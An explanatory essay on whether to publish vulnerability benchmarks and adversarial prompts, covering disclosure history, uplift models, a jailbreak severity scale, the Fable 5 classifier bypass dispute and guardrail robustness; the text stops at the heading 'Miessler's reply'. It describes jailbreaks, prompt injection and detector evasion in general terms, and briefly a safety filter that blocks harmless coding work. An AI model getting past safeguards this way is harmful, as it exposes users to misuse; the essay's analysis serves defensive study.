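# Publishing Vulnerability Benchmarks and Adversarial Prompts: Dual-Use Risks and the Case for Disclosure

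## Security benchmarks, adversarial prompts and publication

A security benchmark is a fixed set of test cases and scoring rules that measures how well an AI model or software tool finds or exploits security weaknesses, or resists attacks. Researchers build benchmarks from vulnerable code, attacks on running programs, and adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make an AI system behave in ways its developer tried to prevent. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt or technique that gets past a model's refusal of harmful requests.

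Anyone who builds a vulnerability benchmark or a set of adversarial prompts has to decide how much of it to publish. Other researchers need the material to check the results and repair their own tools, but attackers may learn from it which attacks work or how to evade a defence. Material that can serve both defence and attack is called dual-use. The debate over publishing it is older than language models, and most of the terms used in today's debate about AI benchmarks come from a long dispute over disclosing software bugs.

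### What the collections contain

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's owner meant to prevent. The simplest vulnerability benchmark is a list of short pieces of code, each with a label: vulnerable or safe. Here is an invented entry, from the ordering program of a café with twelve dishes on its menu:

```
char *dish(int n) {
    return menu[n];
}
```

A customer who orders dish 4,000 gets whatever happens to lie in the computer's memory that far past the menu. The repaired function checks the number first:

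```
char *dish(int n) {
    if (n < 0 || n >= 12) return NULL;
    return menu[n];
}
```

Benchmark builders usually label code by finding recorded changes in which programmers fixed a security flaw, then treating the code before each change as vulnerable and the code after it as safe. This takes little effort, but the labels are often wrong. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, cite an earlier audit that found between 20 and 71 percent of such labels inaccurate.

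The choice of score can also make a useless tool look good. Many papers report F1, which combines the share of a tool's alarms that are right with the share of vulnerable functions it flags. Suppose a tool ignores the code and flags each function with probability p. On a set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, half its alarms are right and it catches a share p of the flaws, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + 2p), or 0.67 if it flags everything. Pair scoring reduces this problem by giving credit only when a tool flags the vulnerable function and also clears the repaired one. The tool that ignores the code does so with probability p(1 − p), which is zero if it flags everything.

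On the set that Cichoń and Dmitruk pooled, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.67 but a pair score of 0.11, because it flagged both functions as vulnerable in 82 percent of the pairs. They could run this comparison across six benchmarks because other groups had released their code pairs, and published averages would not have been enough.

An adversarial prompt set contains several kinds of item. For example, a set might test a library chatbot that must not give away the endings of detective novels. One entry might hold a forbidden request (name the murderer in a certain book), a category (spoilers) and a harmless request on the same subject (name the detective). The harmless request shows whether the chatbot has stopped discussing the book altogether. The adversarial prompt is a further item, such as a plea for help with a crossword clue whose answer is the murderer's name.

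*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) covers 100 kinds of misuse and 100 harmless counterparts. Each harmful row gives a short name for the misuse, the request, a compliant reply, a broader category and the source of the entry. A second language model judges whether each attack worked, and the share that worked is the attack success rate. The choice of judge matters a good deal. On 300 test examples, a rule that searched for set phrases matched the human labels 56 percent of the time, against 90.7 percent for the model that Chao and colleagues chose.

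They also published a repository of the exact prompts that had succeeded. Attackers would find these much more useful than the list of forbidden requests, though it is easy to conflate the two collections when discussing "the benchmark". Attackers already know what they want to ask for, so the list is of little use to them, but they can paste a working prompt straight into a chat window.

### What an attacker could take from each kind of benchmark

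Some benchmarks test whether a detector finds flaws. A detector is a tool that flags vulnerable code, malicious activity or harmful requests. The code pairs above are an example of such a benchmark. Their samples mostly come from flaws that programmers have already repaired in public, so the samples themselves give an attacker little help. Detailed results could help more, because they could show which flaws a popular scanner misses, and those flaws are likely to remain in code that the scanner's users consider clean.

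Other benchmarks test evasion, which means changing an input so that a detector misses what it would otherwise flag. The tester takes flawed code that the detector catches, changes how it looks without removing the flaw, and counts the misses. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI tools for programming, includes experiments in which a model's accuracy on unaltered code did not predict how well it performed when someone was trying to defeat it. Jailbreak sets are also evasion tests, with the model's refusal in place of the detector. The test cases are the sensitive part of an evasion benchmark, because anyone who has them has a way past that particular defence.

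The newest security benchmarks measure whether an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and act over many steps, can exploit flaws by itself. In *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents 13 Android applications and two hours per run to produce one working attack. An evaluator program replays the attack on a clean copy and runs hidden checks for damage. For example, one application reports the phone's location to a home-automation server, which can unlock the front door when the phone arrives home, so one check looks for a forged location. The best agent, given only an obfuscated copy of each application and acting as a malicious app on the victim's phone, broke at least one security property in 53.8 percent of the applications. Building and running the benchmark also uncovered 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities. Such a benchmark can therefore produce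 working attacks on software that people have on their phones now, which a set of old code samples will rarely do.

### The ladder of publishable material

Within any of these benchmarks, a paper can stop at different levels of detail.

| What the paper publishes | What other researchers can do with it | What an attacker still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate scores | Compare tools, if they trust the scores | Everything except the knowledge that the tool fails |
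| Attack categories | Look for the same weakness in their own systems | A method that works within the category |
| A described method | Rebuild the attack and test the claim | Code, skill, and trial and error |
| Code | Rerun the experiment on new targets | A target, computing time and some adjustment |
| Exact working inputs | Repeat the same test, or train a defence on it | Access to a system that still has the weakness |

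Some increases in disclosure add more risk than others, and "code" covers a wide range of material. Code that generates attacks is much more useful to an attacker than code that sets up a test and counts the results. Zhang and colleagues released their code, the test environments and the checks that determine whether an attack has worked.

Other recent releases disclose different amounts. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), which draws on flaws that are not yet public, provides anonymised outcomes and aggregate analyses but withholds the targets, the exploit instructions and the raw records of the agents' runs, so outsiders cannot rerun the experiments. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware that adapts to the defences around it, makes its defensive system open source but gives only an outline of the malware's architecture and some statistics on its behaviour. Chao and colleagues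 went furthest by publishing their exact prompts, whereas *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) favours public averages with controlled access to the details.

### How software security came to coordinated disclosure

Non-disclosure means keeping a software flaw secret from the public indefinitely, whether or not the developer knows about it. Full disclosure means publishing the flaw in detail without waiting for a fix. Coordinated disclosure, often called responsible disclosure, means telling the developer privately first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. The agreed period of silence is called an embargo.

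Security flaws were at first usually kept from the public, and a crisis in 1988 led to the creation of an institution for handling them privately. On 2 November, the Morris worm, a self-spreading program written by a Cornell graduate student, clogged the young internet so badly that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, as *Computer Security* in Communications of the ACM recounts. Twelve days later the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), afterwards the CERT Coordination Center, began work at Carnegie Mellon University. Its founders wanted institutions to have a place to share information they did not want made public. People who found flaws reported them to CERT, which checked them, alerted the vendors and published once a fix existed. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, writes that vendors could avoid publication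 by never producing a fix, that many flaws stayed open for years, and that frustration with this arrangement gave rise to the full-disclosure movement.

The movement's main forum was Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993 for open discussion of vulnerabilities. Subscribers complained about CERT; Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, wrote that its notices often left readers wondering what the bug was. Within hours Vixie (1994), in *Re: Pro Disclosure*, replied that CERT provided a real service by getting word to vendors before everyone else knew. Publishing flaws openly also helped the hackers of the 1990s win acceptance as trustworthy professionals, according to Goerzen and Coleman's history, *Wearing Many Hats*. In practice the camps overlapped. Rauch (1999), who helped run Bugtraq, defended it in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* and noted that many posters told the vendor first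 and published the details only after the vendor had had a chance to act.

The dispute over disclosure intensified in 2001, after a run of destructive worms. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), then head of Microsoft's security response centre, wrote that the security community had given the worms' makers the blueprints they needed. Schneier replied that vendors repaired their products only under public pressure, and that vague warnings without demonstration code let them call a flaw theoretical. Yet he also wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice, and he agreed with Culp that handing out easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible. By then, CERT had set a 45-day limit on how long it would withhold vulnerabilities from the public. Most of what people now mean by coordinated disclosure, which is notifying the vendor first and then publishing by a set date,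 therefore already existed, and companies have since built reporting channels and reward schemes around it.

This history rests on the rejection of security through obscurity, the practice of protecting a system mainly by hiding how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace the objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. They call the modern outlook "security by transparency". They grant that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder, but argue that people who rely on hiding tend to feel safer than they are, and that closed systems miss the outside scrutiny that would have exposed their faults. They do not ask for every detail to be published. As they describe the security community's view, a finder should disclose a flaw in stages,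 and the public should eventually learn of it.

Hall and colleagues, writing for the AI community, warn against copying these procedures whole. One difference they list is that developers tune AI systems to score well on particular measures, and disclosing a measure can make it easier to game. They see no good analogue in security for a system that becomes less useful for its purpose because someone has published how it works. A public benchmark runs this risk through contamination, in which its test material enters a model's training data and the scores no longer measure what they are meant to.

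### The dispute

Both sides of this debate accept that publication sometimes helps attackers. Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 opens his SC Media commentary, *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, with an example that counts against his own position. In December 2025 attackers used a public proof of concept (working code that shows a weakness to be exploitable) for a flaw called React2Shell to target more than 50 organisations within hours of its release. McKee still favours publishing because, he argues, capable attackers write their own exploits anyway and defenders need the code to test their protections. Critics of disclosure emphasise that people had no time to patch. For benchmarks and adversarial prompts, the two sides disagree about how much marginal uplift a release gives attackers, meaning help beyond what they already have or would soon get,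 and whether the gain to defenders outweighs it.

People who publish vulnerability benchmarks and adversarial prompts rely on three arguments, often together. The argument from robustness is that a security tool must work against people who are trying to defeat it. If a known trick defeats the tool, its users and makers should find out, and they need the attack to test and repair it. Chao and colleagues similarly argue that developers can train models on the published jailbreaks to make the models more resistant.

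The argument from rediscovery is that attackers would find the weakness anyway. If others often find the same weakness independently and soon afterwards, a researcher's silence does little to prevent attacks. Rauch made this argument as early as 1999. Chao and colleagues make the related argument that the code for most jailbreaking attacks was public before they published their own prompts.

The argument from prior notice is that developers learned of the weakness privately and had a chance to act before it became public. Chao and colleagues sent their prompts and results to leading AI companies before releasing them.

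## How much a release helps attackers

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to pick an ordinary door lock, although its developer trained it to refuse. The explanation is accurate and a burglar could use it, but the burglar could also learn from a library book or a locksmith's video. Publishing the prompt would embarrass the developer without making homes less safe, because the prompt's marginal uplift (the help it gives burglars beyond what they already have) is about zero.

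A table of the flaws that a popular code scanner misses looks harmless but could save an attacker weeks of trial and error. Judging how much a release helps attackers requires comparing what they could do with and without it, rather than going by how alarming its contents look.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework around this comparison for models whose parameters anyone can download. They pointed out that accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics was already on the internet. Some researchers had treated such models' ability to give this information as a sign of danger.

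Their framework has six steps, which are easy to apply to a benchmark such as a set of altered code samples that a certain scanner fails to flag. The analyst names the threat (someone slipping a flaw into a shared software project), the existing risk (this person can already alter code until the scanner stops flagging it) and the existing defences (other programmers read the change before accepting it). The analyst then gives evidence of what the release adds, which may be a few hours saved or a trick that few people would have thought of. The last two steps are to ask how easily defenders could adapt, for instance by retraining the scanner on the samples, and to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

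Kapoor and colleagues compared seven published analyses of misuse with these steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis fails to show an increase in risk, but its conclusion may still be right. If nobody has measured how much a release helps attackers, neither its critics nor its publisher can claim to have shown whether it is safe.

The comparison also goes out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could find unknown flaws and combine them into complete attacks by itself. The 2024 judgment may have been correct at the time, but it is no guide to the risk of a release now.

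Another approach is to ask how much work an attacker would still have to do to turn published material into a real attack. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a study of dual-use requests to language models, uses a four-level Task Weaponization Score, with higher scores meaning less remaining work. At level 3, an answer supplies a general and reusable means of exploitation but does not yet achieve the attacker's final aim. Two requests about the same severe flaw can get different scores. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* similarly makes disclosure depend on whether a release materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources that an attack requires. Remaining work differs from uplift, however, because republishing a finished exploit that has circulated for years gives attackers nothing new, even though the exploit leaves them almost no work to do.

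### When publishing favours attackers

The fullest account of this balance, Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), grew out of a dispute over a language model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Other teams built similar models and published them, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to show how little the delay achieved. Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that both sides had borrowed their concepts from the debate over software flaws, and asked whether the borrowed arguments still worked for AI.

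Their framework starts with what they call counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from each other. If they would, publication changes little. Attackers must also be able to absorb and apply what they read. Some papers contain everything an attack needs, while others are useless to readers who lack the necessary money, equipment and skills.

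Publication therefore helps attackers of middling skill most, because the best would have found the technique themselves and the worst cannot use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Where it lies depends on what the paper contains. A new scientific insight helps highly skilled attackers who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled ones, because a skilled attacker could write it after reading the paper. A ready-made exploit extends the zone down to novices who run other people's programs without understanding them.

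Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders, who may also know of the problem already. Publishing an attack as a warning is useful when it reveals one of many hidden weaknesses, but redundant when a technology can be misused in only one, obvious way. By this reasoning, another demonstration that chatbots can be jailbroken has little value as a warning in 2026, but a demonstration of an unfamiliar gap in a particular safeguard might be quite valuable.

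Defenders then need people to work on a fix, a flaw that can be fixed, and an easy way to distribute the fix. Software flaws tend to meet these conditions, since programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Disclosure helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone design a stronger bunker.

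Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. For example, criminals had faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. This applies only partly to benchmarks and adversarial prompts, where the weakness is usually in a program or model that somebody maintains.

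The paper also warns that knowledge built for defence can make attacks better. The developers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, also built a detector for them. When they discarded the articles the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of a detector can do the same filtering, and a public benchmark of evasion saves them some of the work.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should give no weight to the common argument that if they do not publish, another group soon will. They would have researchers ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten groups hold the same attack and each publishes because it expects the other nine to, each can truthfully say that its own paper made no difference. This objection is sound against the argument as a policy, but it is less convincing for a researcher who knows that a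 rival's paper comes out tomorrow, because withholding the attack then protects nobody, whatever the field should have done.

### An illustrative model

A few lines of algebra show how these considerations trade off. The model is illustrative and its numbers are invented.

Let A be the number of potential attackers, each of whom makes one attack if they have the technique. A share r of them would have it anyway. Publication gives it to all of them, but also lets defenders stop a share d of the attacks. This leaves:

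- under silence, A·r attacks;
- under publication, A·(1 − d) attacks.

Publishing results in fewer attacks than staying silent only if 1 − d < r, or equivalently d > 1 − r. The share of attacks that defenders stop (d) must be larger than the share of attackers who would not have had the material without publication (1 − r).

With 100 attackers and d = 0.15, publication results in 85 attacks. Withholding the work results in 90 attacks if r = 0.9, which makes publication better, but only 50 if r = 0.5, which makes publication much worse. A researcher who is confident about the benefit to defenders can therefore still get the decision badly wrong by misjudging r, which has to be estimated from evidence on how often attackers find weaknesses independently.

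However, a researcher who does not publish can usually tell the developer privately instead of staying silent. If this lets the developer stop a share d′ of attacks, and only the attackers who would have had the technique anyway have it, A·r·(1 − d′) attacks remain.

| Choice | Attacks if r = 0.9 | Attacks if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 90 | 50 |
| Private notice, d′ = 0.02 | 88.2 | 49 |
| Private notice, d′ = 0.10 | 81 | 45 |
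| Publication, d = 0.15 | 85 | 85 |

At r = 0.9, publication is better than a private notice that the developer mostly ignores (d′ = 0.02) but worse than one that leads to a decent fix (d′ = 0.10). Publication and private notice are equally good when d′ is about 0.056.

Publication is better than private notice only when d > d′ + (1 − r)(1 − d′). It must stop as much harm as private notice would, and also offset the harm from attackers it newly equips. Even if every attacker already had the technique (r = 1), d would still have to exceed d′, so rediscovery alone cannot justify publishing over telling the developer privately. Publication must also reach defenders whom private notice misses, such as the makers of other scanners with the same blind spot, or companies that run their own copies of an open-weight model.

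In the model, every attacker can use what the researcher publishes, which is too pessimistic for most papers. Let s be the share of the remaining attackers who can use it. Publication then leaves A·(r + s(1 − r))·(1 − d) attacks. With r = 0.5, d = 0.15 and s = 0.1, that is about 47, compared with 50 under silence and 85 when everyone can use the release. This supports describing an attack without releasing the code, but only if defenders can still learn enough from the description, since d may fall along with s.

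The model leaves out timing. An attacker who would discover the technique in three years counts the same as one who has it today, so r can look high even when withholding the technique would have given defenders three more years. Defenders also need time to install a fix, and attackers may strike first, as they did within hours of the React2Shell release.

The model also doesn't account for some attacks doing more harm than others. Suppose that ten of the hundred attackers are state teams that already have the technique, and that thirty of the ninety amateurs would have it without publication. Then r = 0.4, and publication with d = 0.15 raises the number of attacks from 40 to 85. But if a state attack does fifty times the damage of an amateur one, total damage falls from 530 units to about 502, because defenders now stop some of the state attacks. If the state teams adapt, so that defenders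 stop only 5 percent of their attacks, damage rises to about 552. Shevlane and Dafoe rightly warn against considering only the most capable attackers when estimating who would have the knowledge anyway, but counting all attackers equally can also mislead.

The model also includes only one benefit of publication, a reduction in attacks. It leaves out others, such as letting scientists check a result. Shevlane and Dafoe restrict their framework in the same way, and Kapoor and colleagues say that theirs cannot settle a release decision because it does not weigh benefits against risks.

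### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In the summer of 2026, after a dispute with the US government over one of its models, Anthropic published a draft method for rating the uplift from jailbreaks, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Its five levels are 0 (none, or informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four factors and adds up the scores to get a provisional level.

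| Factor | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, give attackers the same result | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Attackers need skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
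| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a novice. Ease of weaponisation is how little skill with language models an attacker needs to use a jailbreak once they have the instructions. A jailbreak could take a lot of skill to use and still produce nothing a competent hacker would want.

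If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to block it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a widely used logging component. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and it had found Log4Shell, the capability gain would have been substantial, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to level 0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

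Publishing a jailbreak changes its score mainly by raising discoverability to the maximum, since anyone can then copy the technique. It doesn't change the capability gain. If that gain was zero, publication adds nothing on this scale, as in the lock-picking case.

Collections of adversarial prompts are harder to score, because a prompt written for one model may also work on later ones. A prompt that defeats a weak model's safeguards gives attackers little capability gain today. If it also works on a much stronger successor, the gain jumps when that model is released, and by then the prompt has been public for months. Log4Shell, by contrast, became less dangerous to rediscover as the tools improved.

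Measuring every jailbreak against other available models can also hide an increase in risk that several models create together. Suppose three companies release equally capable models in the same month. A jailbreak of any one of them gives attackers nothing that jailbreaks of the other two would not, so each company can argue that the capability gain is near zero, even though attackers are much better off than a month earlier. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to "someone else will publish" applies to models as well as papers. Anthropic uses the same kind of baseline to decide what to block. It aims to stop its public model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and is more relaxed about flaws they can find.

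### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The dispute that led to the scale began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners. It offered Fable 5 to the public with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and replies.

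Amazon researchers soon found a way past these safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials and then to the Treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. The next day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals without approval, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never before limited the release of a leading AI model.

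The government blames Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that a "highly credible, trusted partner" had identified the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the jailbreak or paused access.

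In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding a narrow jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic also objected that the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and said that a rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.

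Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the tasks to other models, many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

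If these results are right, the jailbreak's capability gain is zero, so the severity scale puts it at level 0 without scoring the other factors. Those factors look less favourable to Anthropic. Asking a model to read code and fix its flaws takes hardly any skill with language models, so ease of weaponisation should be high. Many people would try such a request, so discoverability should be high too, even if Amazon kept its report confidential. Breadth is debatable, because the technique covered one kind of task but exposed several flaws. The level 0 rating therefore depends almost entirely on the finding that the jailbreak added no capability.

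Both sides seem to have accepted this as the right comparison. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not threaten national security because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the danger was what the Mythos-class model could do that others could not, and the dispute was over whether the bypass gave access to those capabilities. Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have extracted from a harder target with the same technique, and capability gain should depend on that too.

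Anthropic also had a lot at stake in the result. It had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed paperwork to list its shares, and Herrera and Nolan describe the export controls as an existential threat to the company. Fortune (2026) noted that the risk of further government shutdowns could create uncertainty about the listing. Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests, and afterwards drafted, with Amazon and other partners, a scale on which its own incident scores zero. This doesn't make the results wrong, and other researchers with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. The government wasn't neutral either, because it had fought Anthropic for months over military use of its models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason to keep quiet.

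Some outsiders supported Anthropic's reading. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received the Amazon report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response was out of line with the report. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* reports that a group of security leaders wrote in a letter that the jailbreak also applied to other models. In late July the non-profit FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards held, whereas Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5's safeguards before that test, so the result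 does not show how strong they were in June.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The outcome is consistent with either account, since officials got the fix they had demanded and Anthropic had said all along that the problem was minor.

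*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, was written while Fable 5 was still offline. It called the severity of the jailbreak contested and proposed that government officials reproduce reported attacks, test them on models from across the industry and judge them on four axes. Three of these (universality, unlocks and diffusion) largely overlap with Anthropic's factors. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or an AI agent acting over many steps. Anthropic's scale doesn't score depth separately, though an attacker can do far more with an agent than with a single answer.

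Who does the scoring matters at least as much as the choice of axes. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, from experience at FAR.AI, that developers listen to jailbreak reports but contest their severity and decide alone when to act. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on the standard severity scores for software flaws. A common scale would let companies and officials argue about the same numbers, but somebody other than the developer would still have to run the weaker models and check the capability gain.

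## Whether the weakness can be fixed

When a researcher publishes a software flaw, most of the benefit comes from a patch. Administrators learn that they need it, install it, and use the published details to check that it works. If no patch exists, they learn of a danger they can do little about, while attackers learn how to exploit the flaw. How much publication helps defenders therefore depends on whether anyone can repair the weakness and how soon the repair reaches the people who need it.

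### Bugs, hosted models and downloaded models

A coding error is the easiest weakness to fix. The café program that looked up dish 4,000 needed one extra line of code, and no rewording of the order can bypass that line.

Real repairs take longer but can be just as final. On 24 August 2026 the security company Wiz reported flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, that let strangers run their own code on sites built with WordPress or Drupal. According to the timeline reproduced in Willison (2026), PHP's maintainers acknowledged the report and began work on a fix on 21 September. They released patched versions on 21 October, the day of the public disclosure. By then a video had helped people write working exploits, which circulated more widely that day. Installing a patched version protected a site from those exploits, however many people had them.

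A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can retrain the model, but adding a filter is quicker. Quanta Magazine explains that companies can filter out forbidden prompts before they reach the model. A new filter protects every user at once, whereas each PHP site has to install its own patch. But a filter stops only what it detects, and cryptographers have shown that such filters will always have holes.

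Those holes can be small. Anthropic describes a two-stage system in which a probe that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that more than 1,700 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. The system refused 0.05 percent of traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for its predecessor. CNAS (2026) adds that testers still found narrower jailbreaks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a new attack method a month later.

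Developers can also accept more false alarms in exchange for safety. Anthropic gives Fable 5's filters what it calls a "safety margin", so they block many requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin may catch jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet, but it also blocks more legitimate work.

The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. A company that runs a copy for its customers can put a filter in front of it if it hears about the weakness. Someone who wants to misuse the model can run a copy without any filter, and no fix will reach that copy. But this person gains little from a jailbreak, because anyone who has the parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing. The larger risk is that a prompt perfected on a downloaded copy also works on a hosted model.

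### Cox's argument against public prompt libraries

In November 2025 the AI security researcher Disesdi Susanna Cox published *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem*, an essay objecting to red teams that put their libraries of test prompts on the open internet. A red team attacks a client's system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. OPSEC, or operational security, means keeping opponents from learning one's methods. Daniel Miessler replied the same day in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (2025), which quotes her at length. He was mainly concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to an AI system, often inside material it reads, such as a web page. The arguments also apply to jailbreaks.

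Cox's argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can patch these attacks. In her words, "There is no security fix."
2. Variants never run out. A developer who blocks 50,000 prompts still leaves a nearly infinite number open.
3. A published prompt is a starting point. The attacker picks one, alters it slightly and tries again until a version gets through.
4. Red teams publish the prompts they use on clients.

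She concluded that a red team with a public library of its test prompts endangers every client it has ever had.

The technical evidence for the second and third premises comes from research on images. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied small alterations that make a classifier misread pictures, including handwritten digits. They found that the misread pictures lay in large connected regions, and that an attacker could alter a picture in about 25 independent directions and still fool the classifier. The more such directions there are, the more likely two models' regions are to overlap, so that a picture made to fool one also fools the other.

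Building on this, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argued in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that testing a model against every possible attack is infeasible. They proposed testing with substitute models, some similar to the target and some dissimilar, to cover a wider range of attacks and make attacking harder. The similarity thresholds they suggest come from image networks. Together, the two papers make it plausible that prompts similar to a successful one also succeed, but neither measured how often that happens with chatbots.

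In June 2026, Cox wrote in *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work* that AI is "unsecurable through guardrails", citing a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's summary, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, drew a milder conclusion. He noted that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find such a prompt, and that adding rules for newly discovered prompts may be effective. He told NIST that the aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford, partly through constant AI red teaming, a practice Cox had called "worthless security theater" in its current form.

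The theorem is also narrower than either summary suggests. It adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that the guardrail cannot verify a truth about how long a computer program must be to print a certain prompt. A filter can block the prompt without verifying this, and in the proof the prompt comes from the set that the policy already blocks. A filter that refuses everything is also perfectly robust, though useless. The long record of successful attacks, more than the theorem, gives good reason to think that usable guardrails will let some attacks through.

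A filter can work even if attackers have an endless supply of prompt variants. Suppose a library chatbot must not reveal the murderer in a mystery novel. There are infinitely many ways to ask, but a filter that removes the murderer's name from every reply handles nearly all of them. It fails if someone gets the chatbot to spell the name backwards. How well a filter protects the chatbot depends on the share of variants that get through and how many an attacker can try.

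### Miessler's reply

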